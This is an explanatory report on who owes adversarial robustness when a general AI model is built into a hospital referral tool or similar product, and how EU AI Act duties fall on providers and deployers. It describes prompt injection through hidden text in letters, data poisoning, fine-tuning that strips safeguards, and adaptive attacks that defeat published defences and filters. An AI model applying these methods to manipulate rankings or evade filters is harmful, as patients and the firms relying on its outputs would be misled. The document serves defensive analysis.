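# Who sets robustness requirements when a general AI model is built into medical, financial and vehicle products

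## General models, the products built on them, and attacks on both

A general AI model is one that its developer trains on broad data for many tasks and that other firms build into their products. Large language models, which take in text and produce text, are the most familiar kind. Training one from scratch takes more data and computing power than most firms have, and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about health care. So a company that sells software to hospitals, banks or carmakers usually starts with another company's model, writes instructions for it and connects it to data.

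Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Some people gain when a product built on a general AI model fails, such as a fraudster whose loan application is wrongly approved. The firm selling the product often cannot inspect the model inside it, as an ordinary manufacturer can inspect what it sells. The company that can inspect the model may not know that it is being used to sort patients or score borrowers. This makes it hard to settle who must make the product resist attack and how much resistance is enough.

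### The three parties

The model developer trains and supplies the general model. The product maker builds the model into a product and sells it under its own name. The deployer uses the product in its work. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (Fabiano, 2025) gives the examples of banks that use AI for credit decisions and hospitals that use diagnostic AI.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses different terms. It calls the firm that builds a model the "upstream developer" and anyone who modifies that model a "downstream developer", whether they do so by fine-tuning (further training on new data), scaffolding (wrapping software around the model) or other techniques. A firm that sells a product built on an unmodified model is not a downstream developer in this sense, though it is still a product maker.

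The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses the word "provider" for both the model developer and the product maker. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and markets it under their own name. "The provider must ensure robustness" can therefore refer to either company.

One organization can also hold two roles. A developer that sells a medical assistant built on its own model is both model developer and product maker. The Act's definition of "downstream provider" expressly includes such developers. A hospital whose IT staff build a tool on a rented model for its own wards is both product maker and deployer.

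In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a firm builds a referral tool on another company's general model. It rents access through an API, which lets its software send requests to that company's servers. When a family doctor's letter reaches the hospital, the tool adds it to a system prompt, the firm's standing instructions, and sends both to the model. It can also fetch earlier notes from the patient's record. The model returns an urgency rating, the tool sorts the referrals by urgency, and booking staff offer appointments in that order. Real clinics are moving in this direction. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on clinical language models, lists preliminary triage among current uses.

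The letters come from outside the hospital, which cannot vet everyone who writes one. Because appointments are scarce, a letter that wrongly moves one patient up the list delays others, who have no way of knowing it happened.

### What adversarial robustness is not

An accuracy test measures how often the tool ranks a sample of ordinary letters correctly, whereas an attacker looks for a letter that makes it fail. Failure rates can be much higher under attack. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested three small, now dated commercial models in simulated consultations. The models gave unsafe recommendations in 3.7% of the ordinary dialogues and 94.4% of the attacked ones.

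Reliability under ordinary variation is closer to adversarial robustness, and people often call both "robustness". *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) divides the concept into resistance to malicious attacks and tolerance of natural changes such as sensor noise. For the referral tool, natural changes would include a bad scan or a misspelt drug name. Past letters show roughly how common those changes are, but they are not a similar guide to attacks, because an attacker can change method once a defence appears. The two categories overlap, though. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) places adversarial inputs inside general robustness, as a special class of error, on the ground that they usually expose weaknesses that matter even without an attack.

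Legal texts also use "robustness" inconsistently. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) places resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" under Article 15(4) of the Act, and protection against adversarial and poisoning attacks under Article 15(5), as a matter of cybersecurity. The July 2026 amendment to the Act, on EUR-Lex, also lists poor robustness separately from vulnerability to attacks by third parties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), however, interprets robustness in Article 15 as covering deliberate attempts to subvert a system's safeguards. A supplier that promises a "robust" product may therefore be promising only that it handles errors such as bad scans, not that it resists attacks.

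Refusal of harmful requests is another separate property. Model developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as help with a weapon, and a jailbreak is a user's attempt to get round that training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards institute NIST, classifies this as "misuse enablement" and distinguishes it from an integrity violation, in which the attacker forces a system to do its own job wrongly. Attackers can use the same technique for either aim. But someone attacking the referral tool doesn't have to request anything that looks forbidden, because "urgent" is one of the tool's normal answers. Lee and colleagues base the *MPIB* benchmark on a similar observation, that a clinically harmful answer can be polite, professional and within policy. A developer's report that its model refuses nearly all dangerous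 requests is therefore weak evidence that the hospital's waiting list is safe from manipulation.

### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made vision systems classify stop signs as speed limit signs, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

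Prompt injection is text or other content that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It works because a language model takes in data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a referral letter can compete with the product maker's system prompt. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* reports a test in simulated medical peer review, in which researchers hid praise for a urology manuscript in text invisible to human readers.

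Data poisoning puts false or malicious material in a model's training data. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text. Poisoned models still scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a product maker that checked only accuracy would probably miss the damage.

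Model theft means copying all or part of a model without permission. A thief may break into the servers that hold the model, but Goh and colleagues note that querying it can be enough to reconstruct part of it. A fraud ring with a copy of a bank's credit-scoring model could test applications on the copy until one passed, without the bank seeing the attempts.

These attacks enter at different points in the supply chain. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a weakness in a general model can affect a wide range of products built on it, and each product can add further ways to attack it. Poison in the rented model would affect the referral tool and every other product built on that model. Hidden text in a letter can reach the model only because the product maker connected it to incoming mail.

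### The five parts of a robustness requirement

A robustness requirement needs five parts before anyone can check it: a threat model, a measure, a pass mark, evidence, and a party answerable for the result. A requirement such as "the tool must withstand attack" is too vague.

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. Vassilev and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows the model's internals, to "black-box", where the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. *MPIB* assumes an attacker who controls either the user's message or a document that the model retrieves, and who cannot touch the system prompt or the model. Every test of the document route starts with the poisoned document already in the model's input, so the result shows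 what happens after that but not how hard it would be to get the document there. For the referral tool, a reasonable threat model would include a stranger who can write a letter and send several versions of it.

The measure is what the tester counts. The usual choice is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim under the stated threat model. *MPIB* grades each answer for severity from 0 to 4 and computes two rates from the same grades:

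rate at threshold *k* = (attacked cases with severity *k* or higher) ÷ (all attacked cases)

With *k* = 2 the result is the benchmark's attack success rate, and with *k* = 3 it is the benchmark's clinical harm event rate. Lowering the attack success rate did not consistently lower the clinical harm event rate, so the choice of measure can change which defence looks best. For example, a tester of the referral tool could count every letter that gains a place through manipulation, or only those that delay a patient with suspected cancer.

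The pass mark is the result that counts as good enough, and many documents do not set one. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of acceptable risk because it depends heavily on the use. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level without giving a number. Choosing a sensible number also requires the threat model. Suppose an attack on the referral tool works one time in a hundred. Someone who sends a hundred letters, each with an independent chance of success, gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 1% rate might be tolerable if the hospital accepts letters only from doctors it knows, and too high if it accepts them from anyone.

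Evidence that a product meets its robustness requirement may be a test report or the findings of specialists hired to attack the product. Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, propose an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim about the system to tests and records the objections that could defeat it. They expect some attacks to succeed, so the maker has to keep revising the argument. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an evaluation captures one moment and may underestimate attackers with more time or luck. Under the method in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, a team may argue that adversarial robustness is irrelevant to a given use if people with safety, AI and domain expertise approve the argument, though it would be hard to defend for a tool that reads letters from strangers.

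The answerable party is the one that must act, and bear the consequences, if the product falls short. The EU AI Act divides this responsibility along the supply chain. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, the provider of a high-risk system (one in a category for which the Act sets binding requirements) must protect it against attacks and describe its robustness, with metrics and limitations, in the instructions for use. Article 55(1) requires adversarial testing by developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most capable general models. Under the amendment on EUR-Lex, the high-risk duties do not apply before December 2027.

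No rule requires a single body to set all five parts of the referral tool's robustness requirement, and in practice they are set by different people who may never have spoken to each other. NIST's report supplies a vocabulary for threat models, but its use is voluntary. Academic researchers designed the measures in *MPIB*. The EU legislature specified who is answerable but required only an "appropriate" level of robustness, so the tool's maker may have to choose its own pass mark until a standard or a regulator supplies one. The hospital can ask for particular evidence before it buys the tool.

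### What each party can see and change

A party can meet a requirement only through the parts of the system it can change. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues list five places to add protection: the interface, a check on inputs, the model itself, a check on outputs, and the later handling of the output. The developer trains protection into the model. The product maker can build most of the rest, and the hospital decides what its staff do with a ranking. Each side also lacks information that the other holds. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers may lack the access they need to find the risks in what they have built, while upstream developers cannot predict every modification.

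The table shows the usual setup for the referral tool, where the product maker uses the model through an API and does not fine-tune it. If the developer released the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), the product maker could also change those, which could weaken the developer's protections.

| | Model developer | Product maker | Deployer (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
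| Weights | Sees and changes them | No access | No access |
| Training data | Sees and chooses it | Sees only what the developer discloses | Sees only what others pass on |
| System prompt | Receives it through the API; does not write it | Writes and changes it | Usually cannot see or change it |
| Tools, such as record lookup | Sees the requests that pass through the API | Chooses and builds them | Grants or refuses access to its records |
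| Users | Knows the product maker as its customer | Designs log-ins and permissions | Chooses and trains the staff |
| Setting: who sends letters, what follows a ranking | Sees little and changes nothing | States the intended use; relies on the hospital for the rest | Sees and changes it |

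## How much of a model's resistance to attack carries over to a product

A developer tests its model with particular inputs, tools and safeguards, and against a particular attacker. A product maker changes some of these conditions as soon as it connects the model to its own data. Some of the model's resistance may carry over, but the tests below give no fixed fraction that a product maker could rely on, and in some of them the same model does well in one setting and badly in another. The firm that makes the hospital referral tool therefore can't assume its product will have the same attack success rate the developer measured.

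### What a low attack success rate measures

Many tests of resistance use a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the attack and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

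Attackers tuned their attacks by repeatedly trying them, scoring the system's responses and revising the most promising attempts. In some tests the attacker was a program, and in others it was one of more than 500 people who joined an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every scenario.

Two of the defences need no access to the model's weights, so the maker of the referral tool could add them itself. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

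These figures don't predict how often an attack on a real product would work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. When they tested filters, the automated attacker also saw the filter's confidence score, whereas someone attacking a hospital's system by letter would see an appointment date at most. But keeping a defence secret gives only limited protection. Against MELON, a defence that compares two runs of the same model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

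*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past each of the eight injection defences tested more than half the time. A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to anyone except attackers who reuse known attacks.

### Inputs and tools that the developer did not test

A new source of text or a new tool gives attackers another way in. VentureBeat cited Anthropic's February 2026 test results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, reading the screen and clicking as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

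Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, has newer figures. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The table shows results with and without an injection filter, which inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic added a second filter that can block the model's actions. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario in the browser test and 200 in the other tests.

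| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios broken at least once, no filter | Scenarios broken at least once, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
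| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Before any filter is applied, the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 ranges from 0.07% to 56.87%, depending on the setting. The settings also rank differently than they did in February's tests of Opus 4.6. The graphical interface was a weak point for Opus 4.6, whereas Fable 5.1 did worst at coding. The attackers may have differed between the two sets of tests, so the levels are hard to compare. But a product maker that had concluded from the February results that coding was the safe setting would have had to reconsider by September.

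None of these tests resembles sorting referral letters. The closest is probably the tool-use part of a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Attacks on Fable 5.1 in that part had a 0.0% success rate after 15 attempts, but they tried to trigger irreversible actions, such as deleting data or moving money, rather than change a ranking.

An average can also hide where the failures are. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, 2.05% of attempts got through with the filter on. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken about 98% of the scenarios. The attacker actually broke 45%, so the successes must have clustered in scenarios that were easier to attack. A product maker would need to know which kind of scenario its product resembles, and it can't learn that from the average.

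Anthropic calls its coding tests deliberately permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know the target system, and they risk detection when they try repeatedly, so it is reasonable to expect attacks to succeed less often in practice. This reasoning is weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker may be able to get a copy and practise on it.

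### Fine-tuning

The maker of the referral tool might fine-tune the model on old letters and the priorities that consultants gave them. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning, even on ordinary, harmless instruction data. This is probably because fine-tuning changes the weights that produce refusals, and the new data contain nothing that would preserve the refusals.

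Those models are now several generations old. Much of the later work that Williams and colleagues cite is about deliberately removing safeguards. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues cheaply removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer could do something similar through a developer's own fine-tuning service, using training examples that each looked harmless. So a developer that offers fine-tuning can't fully protect its safeguards by screening the data customers upload.

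All three studies measured refusals of harmful requests, not resistance to prompt injection. Developers test the two separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, lists jailbreaks and prompt injection under different headings. Applying the 2023 refusal percentages to prompt injection would be a guess.

Models fine-tuned to resist injection provide more direct evidence. Attacks on one of these, MetaSecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark, but Nasr and colleagues raised that to 96% with their search attack. They also beat StruQ, another defence of this type, in every case they tried. They think training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise to new ones. They see more promise in generating new attacks during training, which has given image models meaningful resistance to the kinds of attack used in the training.

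None of these experiments took a model with good resistance to injection, fine-tuned it on a business task and measured the loss. The product maker would have to do that itself, by running the same attacks before and after. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues treat further training as a substantial change, after which any argument about how well the safeguards work needs new evidence. The developer's original test report describes a model that the product no longer contains. (Fine-tuning can also bring a product maker under the AI Act's rules for model developers.)

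### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attack developed on one model may also work on another. Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,804 such attacks, which it selected from public competitions because they had worked well across different models. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. The comparison leaves out models that the competitions had recently targeted, because many of the attacks were tailored to them.

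The browser test gives some idea of how the transfer of attacks depends on the similarity between models. The testers developed the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them unchanged. During the test, a separate misuse filter rerouted about 11% of attempts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Of the 29 successful attacks, 20 were against Opus 4.8 and eight were against Fable 5.1 itself. The attacks succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts that Opus 4.8 handled and 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled. The filter did not select attempts at random, so differences between the attacks, as well as between the models, may explain some of the gap.

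A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so attacks on the parent will probably transfer to it fairly well. Someone attacking the referral tool could therefore practise in private on the underlying model, like the fraud ring with a copied credit-scoring model. Unlike the ring, they wouldn't have to steal anything, because they could rent or download the model. Limiting the number of letters per sender would not prevent this.

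### Changes that the product maker does not make

A product built on a rented model can change while its own code stays the same. For example, Fable 5.1's poor coding results were mostly due to another model. Anthropic's filter for cyber misuse by customers exposed the system to attack, because Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests in place of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter flagged about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through those. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

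Rerouting requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 did not weaken resistance to attack on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the attack success rate was 0.06% for rerouted requests and 0.07% for the others. The effect depends on the kind of work and the attacker. A product maker that chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to prompt injection would need to know how many of its own requests Opus 4.8 would answer.

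Users can at least see this kind of rerouting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes a plan Anthropic announced in June 2026 to alter requests or steer the model without telling the user, in a narrow set of cases related to building frontier AI models. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after heavy criticism. The plan did not concern prompt injection, but it shows that a developer can change how a model behaves without changing its name.

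An announced update can also change how well a product resists attack. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* tells customers that the new version behaves differently from earlier models in a few ways, and it includes advice on instructions written for those models. If the referral tool's maker had adjusted a system prompt until it held up against test attacks, that prompt might work better or worse after the switch. OpenAI retested two of its models when it updated them in October 2026 and published the evaluations in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which has a section on prompt injection.

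If the developer lets customers stay on a fixed version of a model, the product maker can run its attack tests on a new version before switching to it. But the safeguards around a model may change even if its weights don't. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms with different safeguards, so a test result for one form may not hold for the other.

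### Protection that the product adds

A product can also resist attacks that the model alone would not. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret. The only defence that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

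Filtering is easier when the exact text to block is known in advance. The maker of the referral tool can't simply block "urgent", because it is the right answer for some patients. The maker would have to look for indirect signs of an attack, such as a high priority for a letter that mentions no serious symptom. These checks will miss some attacks and delay some genuine emergencies.

The value of a second layer depends heavily on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. Take an example with invented figures. The model stops 99% of injected instructions, and a filter that the product maker adds catches 90% of injected instructions when tested on its own. The share that gets past both is:

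share past both = share past the model × share of those that the filter misses

If the model and the filter fail independently, the filter also catches 90% of the attacks that beat the model, so 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks get past both. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose that every attack that beats the model also beats the filter. The filter still catches 90% of attacks in its own test, but the 1% that get past the model are all among the 10% it misses. The share that gets past both is 0.01 × 1, or 1%, so 100 attempts give about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, as in the earlier calculation for the referral tool. The filter has added no protection against injection.

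Anthropic's coding tests suggest that real systems can fall almost anywhere between these cases. Against the stronger attacker, the injection filter cut the success rate for Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, so about 23% of the successful attacks remained. For Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning, it cut the rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%, so about 81% remained. These ratios are rough because the tests with and without the filter were separate runs. If the filter in the invented example missed 81% of the attacks that beat the model, about 123 attempts would give the attacker the same 63% chance. A product maker that moves its filter to a different model should therefore test the two together again.

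Researchers disagree about how much extra layers of protection can achieve. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues for combining detectors that work by different mechanisms, because an attacker must then evade all of them at once. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through, even when they combined several filters. But three of the four filters they tested were small language models trained on examples of harmless and malicious prompts, and such filters are likely to miss the same attacks. The result is strong evidence against combining similar filters, but weaker evidence against combining a filter with, say, a rule about which senders the tool will trust. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well be the kind that a hospital faces most often.

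### Which defences each party can apply

When a product maker rents a model through an API, only the model's developer can train it to resist attacks, retrain it when a new type of attack appears, or keep poisoned material out of its original training data. The developer can also look for attacks that appear in several customers' traffic, if its contracts and privacy rules allow that. Anthropic runs its injection filters across many of its own products, so a firm that rents Anthropic's model should ask whether its requests pass through those filters too.

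Only the product maker can decide which documents reach the model, what its tools may do, and what happens to an answer. The referral tool's maker could have the model copy symptoms and test results into fixed fields, and have ordinary code rank the referrals by the hospital's written criteria. An instruction hidden in a letter might still corrupt a field, but it could no longer set the priority directly. The code could also check that each copied fact appears in the letter, though this wouldn't catch a doctor who lied about a patient's symptoms. The model's developer can't build these safeguards, because it doesn't know the hospital's criteria or what a normal letter looks like.

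Either can filter inputs and outputs. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues suggest that when the product maker notices an attack that only retraining would fix, it should add constraints to limit the attack in the meantime. For the referral tool, that might mean a temporary rule that staff read every letter from an unfamiliar sender.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it may never be possible to fully mitigate prompt injection. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data separate. Current language models do not have this separation, so the centre advises designers to reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the damage it can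 do. In their report for the US agency NIST, Vassilev and colleagues likewise write that current mitigations do not give full protection, and they suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material.

On that advice, the referral tool's maker should decide in advance how much harm could result if the model followed an instruction injected in a letter. Such an instruction can delay a patient's appointment by weeks if the tool books appointments by itself, but it only takes up some of a nurse's time if the tool just proposes an order for seeing patients and the nurse confirms each change that would push another patient back.

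## Who owes robustness for a high-risk product under the EU AI Act

The maker of the referral tool is free to ignore that advice. But if the EU AI Act classes its product as high-risk, resistance to attack will become a legal duty, from December 2027 for some products and August 2028 for others. The duty falls on the "provider" of the high-risk system, which is normally the product maker, even if it rents a model it can't inspect. A reseller or a hospital can also become the provider, sometimes without meaning to.

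### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*). The consistency requirement is hard to meet with a rented model, because the model can change after the product maker has tested it.

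Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It doesn't name cybersecurity, the heading under which the Act covers attacks. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used. Article 13, which governs the instructions as a whole, covers information about resistance to attack.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. It applies, for example, when a scanned referral letter is missing a page. Backups and fail-safe plans are two ways to provide this resilience. If a system keeps learning after sale, its maker must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

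A letter with hidden instructions falls under paragraph 5, which requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. It also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. A general model may count as a pre-trained component, so a product maker that fine-tunes one could have to deal with poisoning that happened before it used the model.

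Prompt injection is not on the list by name, but it fits the description of inputs designed to make a model err. Paragraph 5 is better read as covering a family doctor who hides instructions to the tool in a letter to the hospital. A maker might argue that this doctor is not "unauthorised", but the doctor is authorised to send letters, not to give the tool instructions. The paragraph probably doesn't cover a doctor who lies about a patient's symptoms, because the tool then works as designed on false information.

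Article 15 names several types of attack but sets no measure or pass mark. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in its provisions. Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in testable terms, but most are unfinished.

The July 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), will give some makers another way to show that they meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. It adds a cross-reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its essential cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. A general cybersecurity assessment could then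 be the main evidence that a product resists prompt injection, even if the assessors paid little attention to that risk.

### Which products are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The second is to be a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I has two sections, and Article 15 applies directly only to products in Section A.

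| Route | Examples | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Credit scoring; pricing of life and health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A | Medical devices that need third-party assessment | Yes, unless the Commission limits it | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B | Vehicles, machinery | No; sector law is to contain matching requirements | Depends on the sector law |

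The referral tool might qualify as high-risk by either route. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) lists healthcare triage among the Annex III uses. Annex III itself refers to emergency triage, so a tool that sorts routine referrals may fall outside it, but the tool could still be high-risk as a medical device. If both routes apply, the amendment requires the maker to follow the medical-device assessment procedure, but it has no similar rule for which start date applies. The maker would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

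A maker can avoid high-risk classification under Annex III if its system does not materially influence the decision, for example because it does purely preparatory work. According to Osborne Clarke, this exception does not apply to systems that profile people, as credit-assessment systems usually do. A maker that uses the exception must still document its reasoning and register the system. The referral tool would probably not qualify, since booking staff offer appointments in the order it produces.

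#### Safety components

The amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component" because the European Parliament and Council thought the old one could make too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The amendment also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

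That exclusion does not apply if the system's failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The system is then a safety component, even if its purpose is convenience. Osborne Clarke gives the example of an AI system that times lift doors. Its purpose may be to move people efficiently, but a malfunction could injure someone.

The exception could also apply to a voice assistant in a car. An assistant that only plays music is unlikely to be a safety component. One that can change driver-assistance settings is harder to classify, because an injected instruction might turn off a warning the driver relies on. The definition doesn't specify whether "malfunctioning" includes behaviour caused by an attacker. Excluding it would be odd, since the danger to the driver is the same.

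#### Third-party assessment

"Third-party conformity assessment" may also include some internal assessments. Osborne Clarke reports that, under the Commission's draft, the test is whether a product is under "enhanced regulatory scrutiny", which includes internal assessments that must use harmonised standards. Many companies had assumed that the second route would not apply to a product its maker could assess internally. The final amendment confirms that high-risk status does not by itself require a manufacturer to use an outside body. If the draft's interpretation is kept, some products will have to meet the full Article 15 duty even though nobody outside the manufacturer has checked their resistance to attack before sale.

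#### Medical devices and vehicles

The duty may still shrink for makers of medical devices and other Section A products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where they can set aside parts of Articles 9 to 15 because sector law already gives equal or better protection.

A carmaker has no direct duty under Article 15, because vehicles are Section B products and only a few of the Act's articles apply to those. The European Parliament and Council expect the sector laws to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Their amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but it requires the Commission to add matching rules to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. It sets no such deadline for vehicles.

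### When the duties begin

The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. Standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the EU legislature postponed both. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The amendment bears the date 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with the legal text.)

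A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the start date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter for public hospitals.

This grace period gives a maker a reason to leave an old product unchanged. Suppose the referral tool goes on sale in 2027 with a model that is easy to attack. Replacing the model with a more resistant one might count as a significant design change and make all the high-risk duties apply at once. The maker could avoid those duties by keeping the weaker model.

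### What the provider and the deployer owe

Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. The referral tool's provider is its maker. The model developer has separate duties for the model. Because Article 15 applies to the whole system, the maker is still responsible to the regulator even though the developer trained the model.

A maker also cannot avoid the robustness duty by giving the tool away under an open-source licence. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

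The hospital's duties are narrower. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires a deployer such as the hospital to use the system according to its instructions and to assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. The deployer must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 does not require the hospital to test the tool against attacks or make it more resistant to them.

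The hospital must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions don't mention hidden text in letters, staff have little reason to look for it. How well the hospital monitors the tool therefore depends partly on how candid the maker has been about its weaknesses.

If the hospital has reason to think using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the maker or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the tool. It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the maker. A bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance counts as meeting the monitoring duty, and it keeps its logs with its other financial records.

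### How a firm becomes the provider

A company can take on the provider's duties for a system that someone else built. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen in paragraph 1 and a fourth, for manufacturers, in paragraph 3.

The simplest way for a company to become the provider is to rebrand the product. If a hospital-software company buys a referral tool and sells it under its own trademark, it becomes the provider even though it has changed nothing in the tool. The company and the original provider may divide the obligations differently by contract.

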